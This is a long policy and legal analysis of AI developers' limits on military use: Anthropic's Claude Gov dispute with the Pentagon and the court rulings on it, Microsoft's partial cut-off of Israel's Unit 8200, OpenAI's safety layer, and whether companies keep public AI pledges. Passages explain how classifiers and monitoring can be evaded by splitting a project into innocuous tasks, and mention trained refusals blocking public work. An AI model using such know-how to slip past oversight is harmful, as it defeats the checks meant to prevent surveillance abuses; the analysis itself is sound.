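The location project from the discussion of contracts shows why this is hard. To attach names and addresses to its phone records, the agency might ask a model for a program that joins two tables, a method for finding where a phone spends most nights, and a routine that puts addresses into a standard format. A delivery company or a city planning its bus routes could ask for any of these. A classifier can't stop the project by blocking these requests without also blocking ordinary database work. The analysts don't have to hide anything,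 because no single task is objectionable.

The same holds for weapons. Software that keeps a camera pointed at a moving vehicle is also useful for monitoring traffic. Whether a person approves each shot depends on equipment and procedures the model may have no information about.

Amodei made this argument in the internal memo that leaked in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, he wrote that a model cannot determine whether there is a human in the loop, whether the data it is analysing comes from Americans or foreigners, or whether the people concerned agreed to its use. Each of Anthropic's two red lines depends on one of these facts.

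Anthropic has the same difficulty with its own limits. In June 2026 it faced a backlash over limits it had built into its Fable 5 model. It defended them as a way to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise the chips they develop. But code that makes a program run faster looks much the same whoever owns the chip. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the limits "do not affect the vast majority of coding and ML work". That statement describes how much work the limits affect, but not how often they stop the wrong person.

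A developer that hosts the model can better infer the purpose of requests by examining many of them together. For example, a hundred separate tasks involving the same file of phone records reveal more about their purpose than any one task does. The developer can also ask for information that the requests lack. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a military system in which a separate layer labels every input with its source. A classifier could act on a label such as "commercial data on U.S. residents". But the military would write the labels, so they would catch an analyst's careless misuse more reliably than deliberate misuse by the department.

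### Monitoring and the architecture of Claude Gov

A developer that serves the model itself can read prompts, link accounts and notice a project as it grows. Anthropic could do none of this with Claude Gov because it couldn't see the prompts or the risk scores that the monitoring tool recorded. At most, the scores could have helped the Pentagon supervise its own staff.

Anthropic also could not alter the model or shut it down. A deployed Claude model doesn't learn from use or change on its own, and the company cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model and offer it as a complete replacement.

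The customer then decides whether to accept the replacement. Before each new Claude model goes into operation, the Pentagon and the cloud providers test its security and evaluate its behaviour. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic only responds to feedback and does not carry out or supervise these evaluations.

Most of this description comes from a court declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector work, who had an interest in showing that Anthropic could not interfere. But the government produced nothing to contradict him, and its lawyers relied on his account of the testing. The facts undermine one fear in Michael's memorandum, that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. They also mean the Pentagon runs exactly the model it tested. If Anthropic discovered that Claude Gov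 helped too readily with bulk surveillance, it could tell the Pentagon and offer a better version, but the old one would keep working as before.

A developer in this position can't be sure that a customer is keeping to the agreed limits, and it can't prove a breach. It might ask for the monitoring tool to send out totals, such as the number of high-risk scores each month, without the prompts. The totals would show a sudden rise without revealing operations. But they wouldn't show what the analysts were doing, and the Pentagon would have to agree to send them.

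### What Microsoft found and what it cut off

Microsoft had more control than Anthropic, because it ran the service. Even so, it did not discover the problem itself.

In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, reviewed documents and found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the company's terms. It also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

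On 6 August, the Guardian and its partners published their report on the stored phone calls and named the customer as Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency. CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance* reported that there were millions of recordings. On 15 August, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultancy.

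Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence for parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The evidence came from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents and messages. The company did not open the ministry's files, because it treats customers' content as private. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

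So Microsoft could measure how much data the customer stored but chose not to look at the contents. It had good commercial reasons for this, since a bank or a hospital would be unlikely to use a cloud company that reads its customers' files in response to press accusations. A developer that hosts a model for a government will be under similar pressure to promise not to read prompts. If it does, it gives up much of what hosting lets it see, although it can still end the service.

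Microsoft then disabled particular subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, for one unit of the ministry, but kept supplying cybersecurity and other services. It had discussed the decision with the ministry and, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, had given officials a chance to show that they were using the disabled services properly. A partial cut-off like this is easier to carry out than ending a contract because it disrupts both sides less and lets the permitted work continue.

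The recordings had probably gone by the time Microsoft acted. Extracts from The Guardian's reporting on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre indicate that Unit 8200 moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks earlier. Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, but the surveillance could continue if the unit moved the calls to Amazon, as intelligence sources said it planned to.

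Faster detection might have made the withdrawal more effective. Microsoft has since promised to review national security contracts more strictly before signing them, and to let employees report concerns anonymously through a channel called Trusted Technology Review. Both measures, like the original discovery, depend more on people than on software.

### OpenAI's safety layer and the charge of theatre

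The safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement are cloud-only deployment, classifiers and security-cleared staff, some of whom will work alongside the government. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over these safeguards and does not supply models without safety training. It says this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), the company also wanted to be able to keep strengthening its monitoring as it learned from actual use.

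If the system works as described, OpenAI has several powers over its model that Anthropic lacked over Claude Gov. OpenAI itself argued that other developers had reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. The District Court's findings support that description of Claude Gov's two limits.

But in early March part of this system was still only planned. OpenAI published its account on 28 February. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's national security policy lead, Connie LaRossa, said the following Wednesday that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", with a three-month implementation period to settle technical mechanisms and particular uses. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that OpenAI was not yet available on the Amazon cloud that the government uses.

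Amodei wrote in his memo that safeguards of this kind were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military applications. He gave no measurements to support the percentages, and he was writing about a rival within hours of its deal. Even people who had sided with Anthropic criticised the memo, and Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei apologised for it. In the memo, he also complained that Palantir had offered both companies a classifier that he thought was really meant to placate unhappy employees. That complaint may not apply to OpenAI's system, since a person who knew the company's plans told The Information that OpenAI was not working with Palantir on Pentagon projects.

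His technical argument is stronger than his percentages, but it applies to some parts of the safety layer more than others. Cloud-only deployment doesn't depend on recognising a request. A drone that has to choose targets after losing its radio link can't use a model in a distant data centre, whatever the prompt. OpenAI concludes that fully autonomous weapons are impossible under its contract because they would need a model on the device. That is true of weapons that work without a connection, but in the earlier example of one operator and 40 drones, a cloud model could select the targets as long as the link held.

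Cloud-only deployment does nothing to prevent mass surveillance, which takes place in data centres. For that, OpenAI relies on its classifiers and its staff. The staff matter most, because classifiers can miss surveillance tasks that look ordinary. An engineer who works with the analysts can ask what a database is for, which no classifier can do.

But she learns only what the government lets her learn, because it decides who gets a clearance and which projects a cleared person may know about, and it can withdraw both. If she discovers a breach in a classified project, she may not be free to describe it to colleagues without clearances, including the executives who would have to decide whether to end the contract. OpenAI would need an agreed way for her to report it to a few cleared executives or lawyers.

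Microsoft's experience suggests that local staff may also side with the customer. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, is leaving after an internal investigation into the unit's work for the defence ministry, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), which cites the Israeli newspaper Globes. The investigation looked at whether the unit had been open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The Guardian reported that it also examined whether employees felt divided loyalties. Microsoft's public summary doesn't mention the departures or the question of loyalties, but the company says it will change how it handles security clearances in certain countries. OpenAI's engineers will be in a similar position, because they will both support and monitor the military staff they work with.

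A test could settle the dispute over whether the safeguards are theatre. OpenAI and the Pentagon could have cleared staff run imitations of banned projects among the ordinary traffic, without warning the people who watch the alerts, and count how many of the imitations those people noticed. They could publish the detection rate and the number of false alarms without disclosing any real operation. Until someone does this, outsiders have only OpenAI's confidence and a rival's guess to go on.

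### New versions and withdrawal of access

A developer that can't change a deployed model can still decide what to train next. Anthropic could build its limits more firmly into a new version of Claude Gov, or decline to offer a new version. This pressure works slowly because the customer keeps the old model and loses out only as newer ones improve. The customer can use that time to find another supplier.

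On a hosted service the developer can act at once, which worries customers. Wei and Shu, who take the customer's side, warn that a supplier can write its restrictions into the model, that an update can change the model's "willingness to process certain requests", and that the threat of withdrawal changes the bargaining even if the supplier never carries it out. The customer may also be unable to find out why the model suppressed an answer at a critical moment. None of this requires bad intentions by the supplier. In the CDC case, for example, ordinary commercial safeguards got in the way of public work.

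Wei and Shu's remedy is to make every model replaceable. The military would have the right to keep a chosen version of a model and return to an earlier one. It would also convert all models' answers into a common format and plan for working without any given model. The state would own the layer containing the rules on refusals and permitted uses. The paper is a conceptual argument, and Wei and Shu have not tested the design.

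A customer that follows this advice weakens most of the developer's technical means of holding a limit. Keeping an old version protects the customer from refusals added in later ones, and having a substitute ready means it loses little if the developer withdraws the model. The design would still include some of what Anthropic wanted. No model output could directly trigger an attack, designated people would have to approve consequential actions, and the system would keep full records of prompts, versions and human decisions. However, the state could rewrite these rules without asking the developer, and Anthropic wanted a limit that could not change without its consent.

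How quickly a model can be withdrawn depends on how deeply the customer has built it into its work. When Trump ordered agencies on 27 February to stop using Claude, the Office of Personnel Management, which runs the civil service, announced that it had blocked access "effective immediately". The Pentagon gave its components 180 days. Cutting off a hosted military model overnight would do far more damage than cutting off an office assistant, so the developer would be slower to do it and the customer would have more reason to resent the developer's power to do so. Agreeing in advance on partial steps, such as suspending one project's access while the rest continues, would make that power easier for the developer to use and less alarming to the customer.

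Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot cut off the people who have downloaded them. It can take the file off its website and publish a safer version, but existing copies will keep working. If the developer has a red line against some use, it has to determine before publication whether the model is capable of that use, because afterwards it can only sue the users it manages to identify.

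## Can a government penalise a supplier for refusing?

A government agency may stop buying from a supplier whose terms it rejects. Anthropic never disputed this, and Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, who ruled for the company, wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor.

The lawsuits were about what the government did beyond that: the president's order that every federal agency stop using Claude, Hegseth's ban on dealings between military contractors and Anthropic, and the two supply chain risk designations. Anthropic estimated that the restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than its Pentagon agreement was worth.

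### Two laws and two courts

Congress wrote Section 3252 after worrying in 2010 that global supply chains had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The law lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces. The exclusion must address the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Just Security describes the law as a tailored power to override normal contracting for the most sensitive military systems. The law doesn't authorise the Secretary to bar a company from other agencies or to make contractors end unrelated business with it.

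FASCSA, passed in 2018, gives a similar power to the head of any executive agency. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must normally recommend the exclusion jointly, and the agency must give notice of it before acting. Hegseth invoked an exception for urgent national security interests, which lets the agency act sooner.

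Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains why Anthropic had to sue twice. Challenges to a FASCSA exclusion go directly to the D.C. Circuit, while challenges to the Section 3252 designation and the two directives belonged in an ordinary trial court. Neither court reviews the other's rulings.

### The March injunction and the April refusal

On 26 March, Lin became the first to rule, issuing a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until a court decides the case. It suspended both directives and the Section 3252 designation. In the order, she called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" and the security label "Orwellian", according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026).

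Anthropic also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the FASCSA designation while that case went on. The court refused on 8 April. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) attributes the order to the same three judges who later decided the case. They said they were not yet considering who was right. They accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover its losses from the government even if it won.

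The judges weighed that harm against the danger of a court managing the Pentagon's choice of AI technology during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them as describing Anthropic's side of the balance as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They agreed to hear the case quickly, but the designation stayed in force for more than five months before they ruled on it. A supplier that wins such a case may have lost its customers by then.

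### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those measures. The government didn't contest the deterrent effect, but argued that a dispute over contract terms involves no speech. Lin disagreed, because contract talks can raise matters of great public concern. She treated both Anthropic's public statements and its private explanations to the Pentagon as protected speech.

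She relied on what officials had written as evidence of motive. Hegseth's post condemned Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum linked the growing risk to the company's hostility in the press. She thought announcing the punishment on social media before the formal process had begun made little sense except as a way to make a public example of the company.

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin found that it had not proved this. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years while the government gave the company clearances and praised it, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers reported on the talks. The government had also told the court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter future models whatever the contract said, so by that account Anthropic could not have avoided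 the penalty by signing.

Hegseth's January memorandum had changed the Pentagon's policy on supplier limits, so the two years of good relations are weaker evidence than they look. That change explains why the Pentagon would drop Anthropic, but not why a housing regulator should drop it too or why contractors should end non-military business with it.

Courts give the government more latitude when it acts as an employer or a buyer than when it governs. Lin held that these measures went beyond buying because they made a public example of Anthropic, which she considered a use of sovereign power. Such an example works by deterring others, here presumably other AI companies and defence contractors. She added that Anthropic would also have won under the test that gives the government more latitude.

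Lin's second ground was due process, the constitutional requirement of notice and a hearing before the government takes certain things away. She did not need to find that Anthropic had a property right to future contracts, because the government had damaged its reputation and removed its right to compete for federal work. The company learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Lin thought an earlier hearing would have mattered, because Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and this rested on a misunderstanding the company could easily have corrected. The government had shown no urgency that justified skipping notice and a hearing.

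Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. She read the law as a response to covert acts and hacks, and Anthropic had stated its position openly. By the summer the government had stopped arguing that the company could interfere with a deployed model, and argued instead that it might supply a "poisoned" update. Fortune (2026) reported that government lawyers at a 30 July hearing called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them. But that is true of every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than the others. Only the government's distrust still set Anthropic apart, and Lin held that distrust of a stubborn or critical supplier does not make it an adversary.

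The Pentagon had also skipped steps required by law and its own regulations. It recorded no discussion of milder measures in its own files or in its letters to Congress. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. The government called these errors harmless. Lin replied that Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information.

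Anthropic lost outright on one claim, that the president had no authority from Congress or the Constitution to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin found that the company had cited procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly lacked the power. A later president might therefore issue the same order in neutral language, and a supplier could not rely on this ruling to argue that the order exceeded presidential power.

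Lin set aside the designation and granted a permanent injunction. She refused the government a seven-day pause, noting that it had obeyed the March order for five months without identifying any harm.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a risk the statute covers.

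FASCSA defines supply chain risk as the danger that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Anthropic argued that the words around "manipulate" show that Congress meant hostile acts. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority answered that "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent, and that what the supplier does to the product matters, not why.

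On that reading, training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called the manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk, while accepting that the company acted with "noble intentions". Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models had contributed much to the government's defeat in California, but it did not help Anthropic here because the majority reasoned that training done before delivery could still constrain military operations afterwards. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the majority also relied on Anthropic's ability, in theory, to supply updates.

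The majority has a good textual argument, because Congress used "adversary" in the older law and "any person" in the newer one. The supplier's good intentions also don't help a commander whose system refuses a task in the middle of an operation.

This reading is difficult because it covers so much. Every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon's other AI suppliers also manipulate their products in this sense. Anthropic differs from them in that the Secretary found that the risk is significant and that no milder measure is reasonably available, and the majority largely left that judgment to him.

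The reasoning also fits Anthropic's two red lines poorly, because on Claude Gov they were purely contractual, and a contract term doesn't change how a model works. The refusals the CDC encountered came from the commercial version of Claude.

Anthropic's remaining arguments also failed. Mondaq reports that the majority found the Pentagon had sufficiently shown that no less restrictive alternative would work. The judges treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedures before the exclusion as harmless error. They also concluded that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and had no connection with its public advocacy on AI safety.

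### Judge Henderson's objections

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* quotes her as saying at the oral argument on 19 May that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" and that the department had not supported its finding of any supply chain risk, "much less a significant" one. Her colleagues were more worried about the technology. Rao called it "a fundamental black box", and Katsas said a model might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

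Henderson's remarks from the bench indicate her thinking but are not her dissent. They do cast doubt on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary, according to which she argued in dissent that Anthropic *did* fall within the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. That would mean she agreed with the majority on the main question, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

### The same facts, judged twice

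Both courts were looking at the same dispute, and largely at the same record.

| Question | District Court, under Section 3252 | D.C. Circuit, under FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Had the Pentagon ruled out milder measures? | No | Yes |
| Did the procedural errors matter? | Yes | No, they were harmless |
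| What caused the penalty? | Public criticism | A refused contract term |
| Outcome | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The two laws are worded differently, which explains the first two rows. The D.C. Circuit said so, and distinguished Lin's ruling instead of rejecting it. A court can hold, without contradiction, that Anthropic is not an adversary but does manipulate its own product.

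The wording of the laws can't explain why the courts disagreed about what caused the penalty, because the officials' reasons didn't depend on which law they cited. The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin had the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors before her, including the insults in them, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the formal exclusion. But the Pentagon adopted both designations on the same day and for the same reasons, which included Anthropic's conduct in the press. Lin's account of the motive fits the Pentagon's own memorandum better. The majority's account is easier to defend if the question is only whether the refusal alone would have led the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems, which it probably would have.

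The courts also differ on notice. Lin relied on *Hesai*, in which the D.C. Circuit itself had ruled on 18 August that the government must normally warn a company before labelling it a Chinese military company. That court had declined to assume that a chance to respond would have made no difference. Five weeks later the Anthropic panel found the missing procedure harmless. Even if Anthropic had won on this point, the designation might have stayed, because the *Hesai* court sent the label back for reconsideration but left it in place meanwhile.

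### What the rulings mean for a supplier that refuses

A developer that refuses an "any lawful use" clause in private and never mentions it publicly can expect to lose the contract, and has no good legal complaint about that. If the agency then uses Section 3252, Lin's reading of that law would help the developer, because a position stated openly in a negotiation is not sabotage. Her retaliation ruling would help much less. Private objections can count as protected speech, but there would be no hostile posts about the developer's public statements as evidence of motive. Under FASCSA, silence gives little protection, since the D.C. Circuit treated the refusal itself as a sufficient reason. The government maintained throughout that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had said nothing in public.

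A developer that refuses publicly has a stronger constitutional claim than one that refuses privately, at least before a judge who follows Lin. But the claim depends largely on what officials write. Hegseth and Michael tied the punishment to Anthropic's rhetoric in documents that a court could read. A more careful department would write a memorandum about contract terms and reliability, and the supplier would then have to prove a retaliatory motive without written evidence of it.

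A limit trained into the model carries the most risk under FASCSA because it directly fits the D.C. Circuit's idea of manipulation, even if the developer discloses it. Disclosure should help under Section 3252, since Lin distinguished open positions from covert acts. Trained refusals are the main safeguard that still works on a customer's closed network, but they are also the most likely to get the supplier excluded. A developer whose limit exists only in the contract can better argue that it has manipulated nothing, but the contract can't stop a breach. Even that argument may fail, because Mondaq reads the ruling as also covering contractual restrictions that risk denying the government a function it needs.

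The government can also choose which law to use. Any FASCSA challenge of this kind will go to the D.C. Circuit, which isn't bound by Lin's ruling and whose reading of the law now favours the agency. According to National Law Review, the D.C. Circuit's decision may let agencies use a law traditionally aimed at hostile or compromised suppliers against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with operational needs.

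According to Mondaq, the exclusion applies only to work on covered contracts, and a contractor has to remove Anthropic's products only after a contracting officer directs it to in writing. A defence company can keep using Claude in an unrelated commercial business, though it should be ready to document the separation. FASCSA therefore doesn't let an agency cut a supplier off from the whole economy. A developer with mostly private customers may be able to tolerate the exclusion to keep a red line, but it could ruin one that sells mainly through defence contractors.

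### How far could the Defense Production Act go?

Both rulings concern exclusion. Hegseth had also threatened to do the opposite and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its two restrictions. He never issued such an order, so neither court had to decide whether it would have been lawful.

The Act's best-known power lets the president require a company to accept orders that he considers necessary for national defence, and to fill them ahead of other customers' orders. That clearly covers a supplier that is too busy to serve the Pentagon, but Anthropic was already serving it, and the disagreement was over the terms.

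The Commerce Department's regulations under the Act let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or if the order is for something the company doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of its regular terms and that it has never sold an unrestricted Claude. The government could answer that Anthropic had already rewritten the policy for the Pentagon, so the terms were negotiable. It could also have the department override these grounds for refusal, or use a separate power in the Act to allocate materials and services on conditions the president thinks necessary.

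The government's position would be strongest if it only wanted the contractual limits lifted, because Claude Gov was already running on systems outside Anthropic's control and no engineer would have had to do anything. An order to train a new model without certain refusals, by contrast, would require Anthropic's staff to create something the company doesn't offer, and the company would probably argue that the government was forcing it to express views it rejects. Lin's ruling wouldn't settle that argument, because she protected what Anthropic said about its red lines and did not decide whether training a model is a form of speech.

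If the Act didn't reach that far, the president would need another source of power. In *Youngstown*, the 1952 case that stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills, the Supreme Court required such orders to rest on an act of Congress or the Constitution. Anthropic's similar claim failed before Lin, but it concerned an order to stop buying from a company. An order compelling a company to produce something is much closer to Truman's order.

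If a developer obeyed a valid order, the Act would at least protect it from damages for what it did to comply.

### Where the appeals stand

The D.C. Circuit delayed the effect of its judgment for seven days so that Anthropic could ask the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic filed a petition, which the government opposes, and it was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. A rehearing would normally set aside the panel's ruling while the full court reconsidered the case, but the designation would remain in force unless the judges also suspended it, which they declined to do in April.

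The California case has progressed less. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April without seeking an emergency stay, and both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit. The appeal was still open in October (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). An appeal from a preliminary injunction usually loses its purpose once the trial court issues a permanent one, so the government would normally have to appeal the August ruling separately to overturn it.

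## What does a public commitment add, and have such commitments lasted?

Announcing a limit gives others a way to punish the developer for retreating from it. Employees can resign, customers can leave, investors can ask what else the company will give up, and reporters can print the old promise next to the new policy. This pressure falls on the developer and does little to restrain a customer who breaks the limit on a classified network, where none of these people can see the violation.

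Political scientists call the penalty for backing down in public an audience cost. James Fearon developed the idea in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In his model, two governments in a crisis choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses standing at home, and the loss grows as the public confrontation goes on. Leaders who were never willing to fight tend to back down early, when they have less standing to lose, so each side learns something about the other's willingness to fight from how long it persists. Fearon concluded that the side whose audience punishes retreat more heavily is less likely to back down.

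In the earlier numerical example, the developer lost 50 by conceding and 200 by refusing and suffering the penalty. Suppose it has announced its limit, and would lose another 200 in departing staff and customers if it retreated. Conceding would then mean losing 250 instead of 200, so it refuses. But if the added loss were only 100, it would still concede, and would end up 100 worse off than if it had kept quiet. A developer that expects to give in under a severe penalty should therefore not announce the limit.

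Publicity also makes it harder for the customer to back down. In the example, the customer is 40 better off letting the developer keep its limit than carrying out the penalty. But officials who have publicly promised to punish a refusal may lose more than 40 by letting the matter drop. In Fearon's model, a crisis that goes on long enough reaches a point after which neither side will back down.

Survey experiments support part of this. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz asked Americans to judge a president in an invented crisis. They disapproved more of a president who threatened force and then backed down than of one who stayed out from the start. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that a president could reduce this disapproval by saying that new information had changed his mind. Developers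 can give the same explanation, since outsiders can rarely check what a company has learned.

### Public vows and private drafts in February 2026

In their emails during the Pentagon talks, Michael and Amodei both mentioned the "noise" in the press, and Amodei complained about public remarks by administration officials. Their drafts were still converging. Then Amodei refused publicly, and the next day Hegseth wrote that the department's position "has never wavered and will never waver" and ended with "This decision is final." Trump wrote that the government would not do business with Anthropic again. Any official who later accepted the two limits would have had to explain those statements.

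Michael was still exchanging contract language on 4 March. The US District Court for the Northern District of California saw the private negotiation and the public punishment as separate courses of action, and thought it plausible that the government "would have quietly made a deal" once the punishment was over. That fits Fearon's account, because the two sides could still make a concession by email that had become harder to make in public.

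OpenAI faced a public backlash and got stronger wording on surveillance from the Pentagon within days of signing. The Pentagon could present the change as an improvement to an existing agreement, but giving Anthropic the same wording would have looked like backing down.

Political leaders can sometimes break their own vows without penalty. According to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, Trump and Amodei had dinner in the autumn, while government lawyers were still defending the blacklisting. Fearon's mechanism works only if the audience minds inconsistency, and Trump's supporters may not have minded this one.

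### What Google and OpenAI promised and withdrew

Google's pledge began with staff protests against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret drone footage. In 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Google told staff in June that it would not renew the contract.

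On 7 June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles that listed applications the company would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". But Pichai said that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, and the principles stated that the list "may evolve".

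The list lasted more than six and a half years. On 4 February 2025 Google replaced it with a general promise of "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post, citing global competition for AI leadership and arguing that democracies should lead in the technology.

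By then, Google's staff had reason to think that a protest might cost them their jobs, because the company had dismissed about 50 employees in April 2024 after protests against Project Nimbus, its contract with Israel. The Pentagon's programme had also continued after Google left. By 2026 Palantir's Maven platform was using Claude for intelligence assessments and target identification (Abiri 2026, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*).

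OpenAI gave up its limit with much less notice. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses and weapons development. The new version kept a ban on using the service to develop or use weapons but dropped the broader phrase. The Intercept reported the deletion two days later. OpenAI said it wanted a clearer policy based on universal principles, such as not harming others, and that some national security work fitted its mission, including a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency.

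The old wording was a poor red line because it covered a military hospital's paperwork as well as missiles, and because OpenAI had come to want some of the business it excluded. But the company could have added an exception for defensive cybersecurity and kept the rest. Deleting the phrase also opened the way to uses that OpenAI had not mentioned in its explanation.

Abiri, a law professor, cites OpenAI's record on advertising as further evidence that voluntary principles "persist until they become inconvenient". Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in May 2024 that combining advertising with AI was "uniquely unsettling" and that ads would be "a last resort". In January 2026 OpenAI announced personalised ads. Altman's wording had left open the possibility of ads, so this was a weaker promise than Google's.

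### Anthropic kept one pledge and dropped another

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the training of more powerful models to safety measures. The company committed to "pause the scaling" of its models whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect without that commitment on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

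So Anthropic abandoned its best-known safety promise in the same week that it risked its government business for two others.

| Pledge | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms | June 2018 | Dropped February 2025 |
| OpenAI: no "military and warfare" use | Before 2024 | Dropped January 2024 |
| OpenAI: advertising only as "a last resort" | May 2024 | Ads announced January 2026 |
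| Anthropic: pause if safety measures fall behind | September 2023 | Dropped February 2026 |
| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | In the Pentagon's terms from the start | Kept February 2026, restated October 2026 |

Five pledges from three companies are too few to establish a rule. The only one that survived faced its first serious test less than a year ago, and Google's list looked secure for far longer than that before the company dropped it. Still, the pledges differ in a few notable ways.

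Competition undermines a promise to pause more than a promise to refuse certain uses. A developer that pauses while its rivals continue may lose its position without making the world any safer, which was roughly the argument for dropping the pause. But a developer that refuses to take part in mass surveillance stays out of it whatever its rivals do. Google's pledge was also a promise to refuse certain uses, but it didn't last.

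Whether a commitment lasts also depends on the cost of keeping it. A pause would have stopped the work on which all of Anthropic's revenue depends. Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint. The threatened penalties went well beyond those contracts, so the refusal was still costly, but it left most of the business intact.

The companies that dropped their pledges also chose when to do so. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each revised their own document, with no deadline and no customer publicly demanding the change. Hegseth, by contrast, demanded that Anthropic drop its two limits by a fixed hour while the press watched. The public would have seen agreement as surrender, so the audience cost was very high. The Pentagon might have had more success if it had waited for Anthropic's next routine revision.

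The breadth of each commitment probably mattered too. Anthropic had given up most of its other restrictions and was defending limits on two uses, each of which it could describe in a few words. OpenAI's phrase covered a whole sector, so every attractive military project gave the company a reason to delete it.

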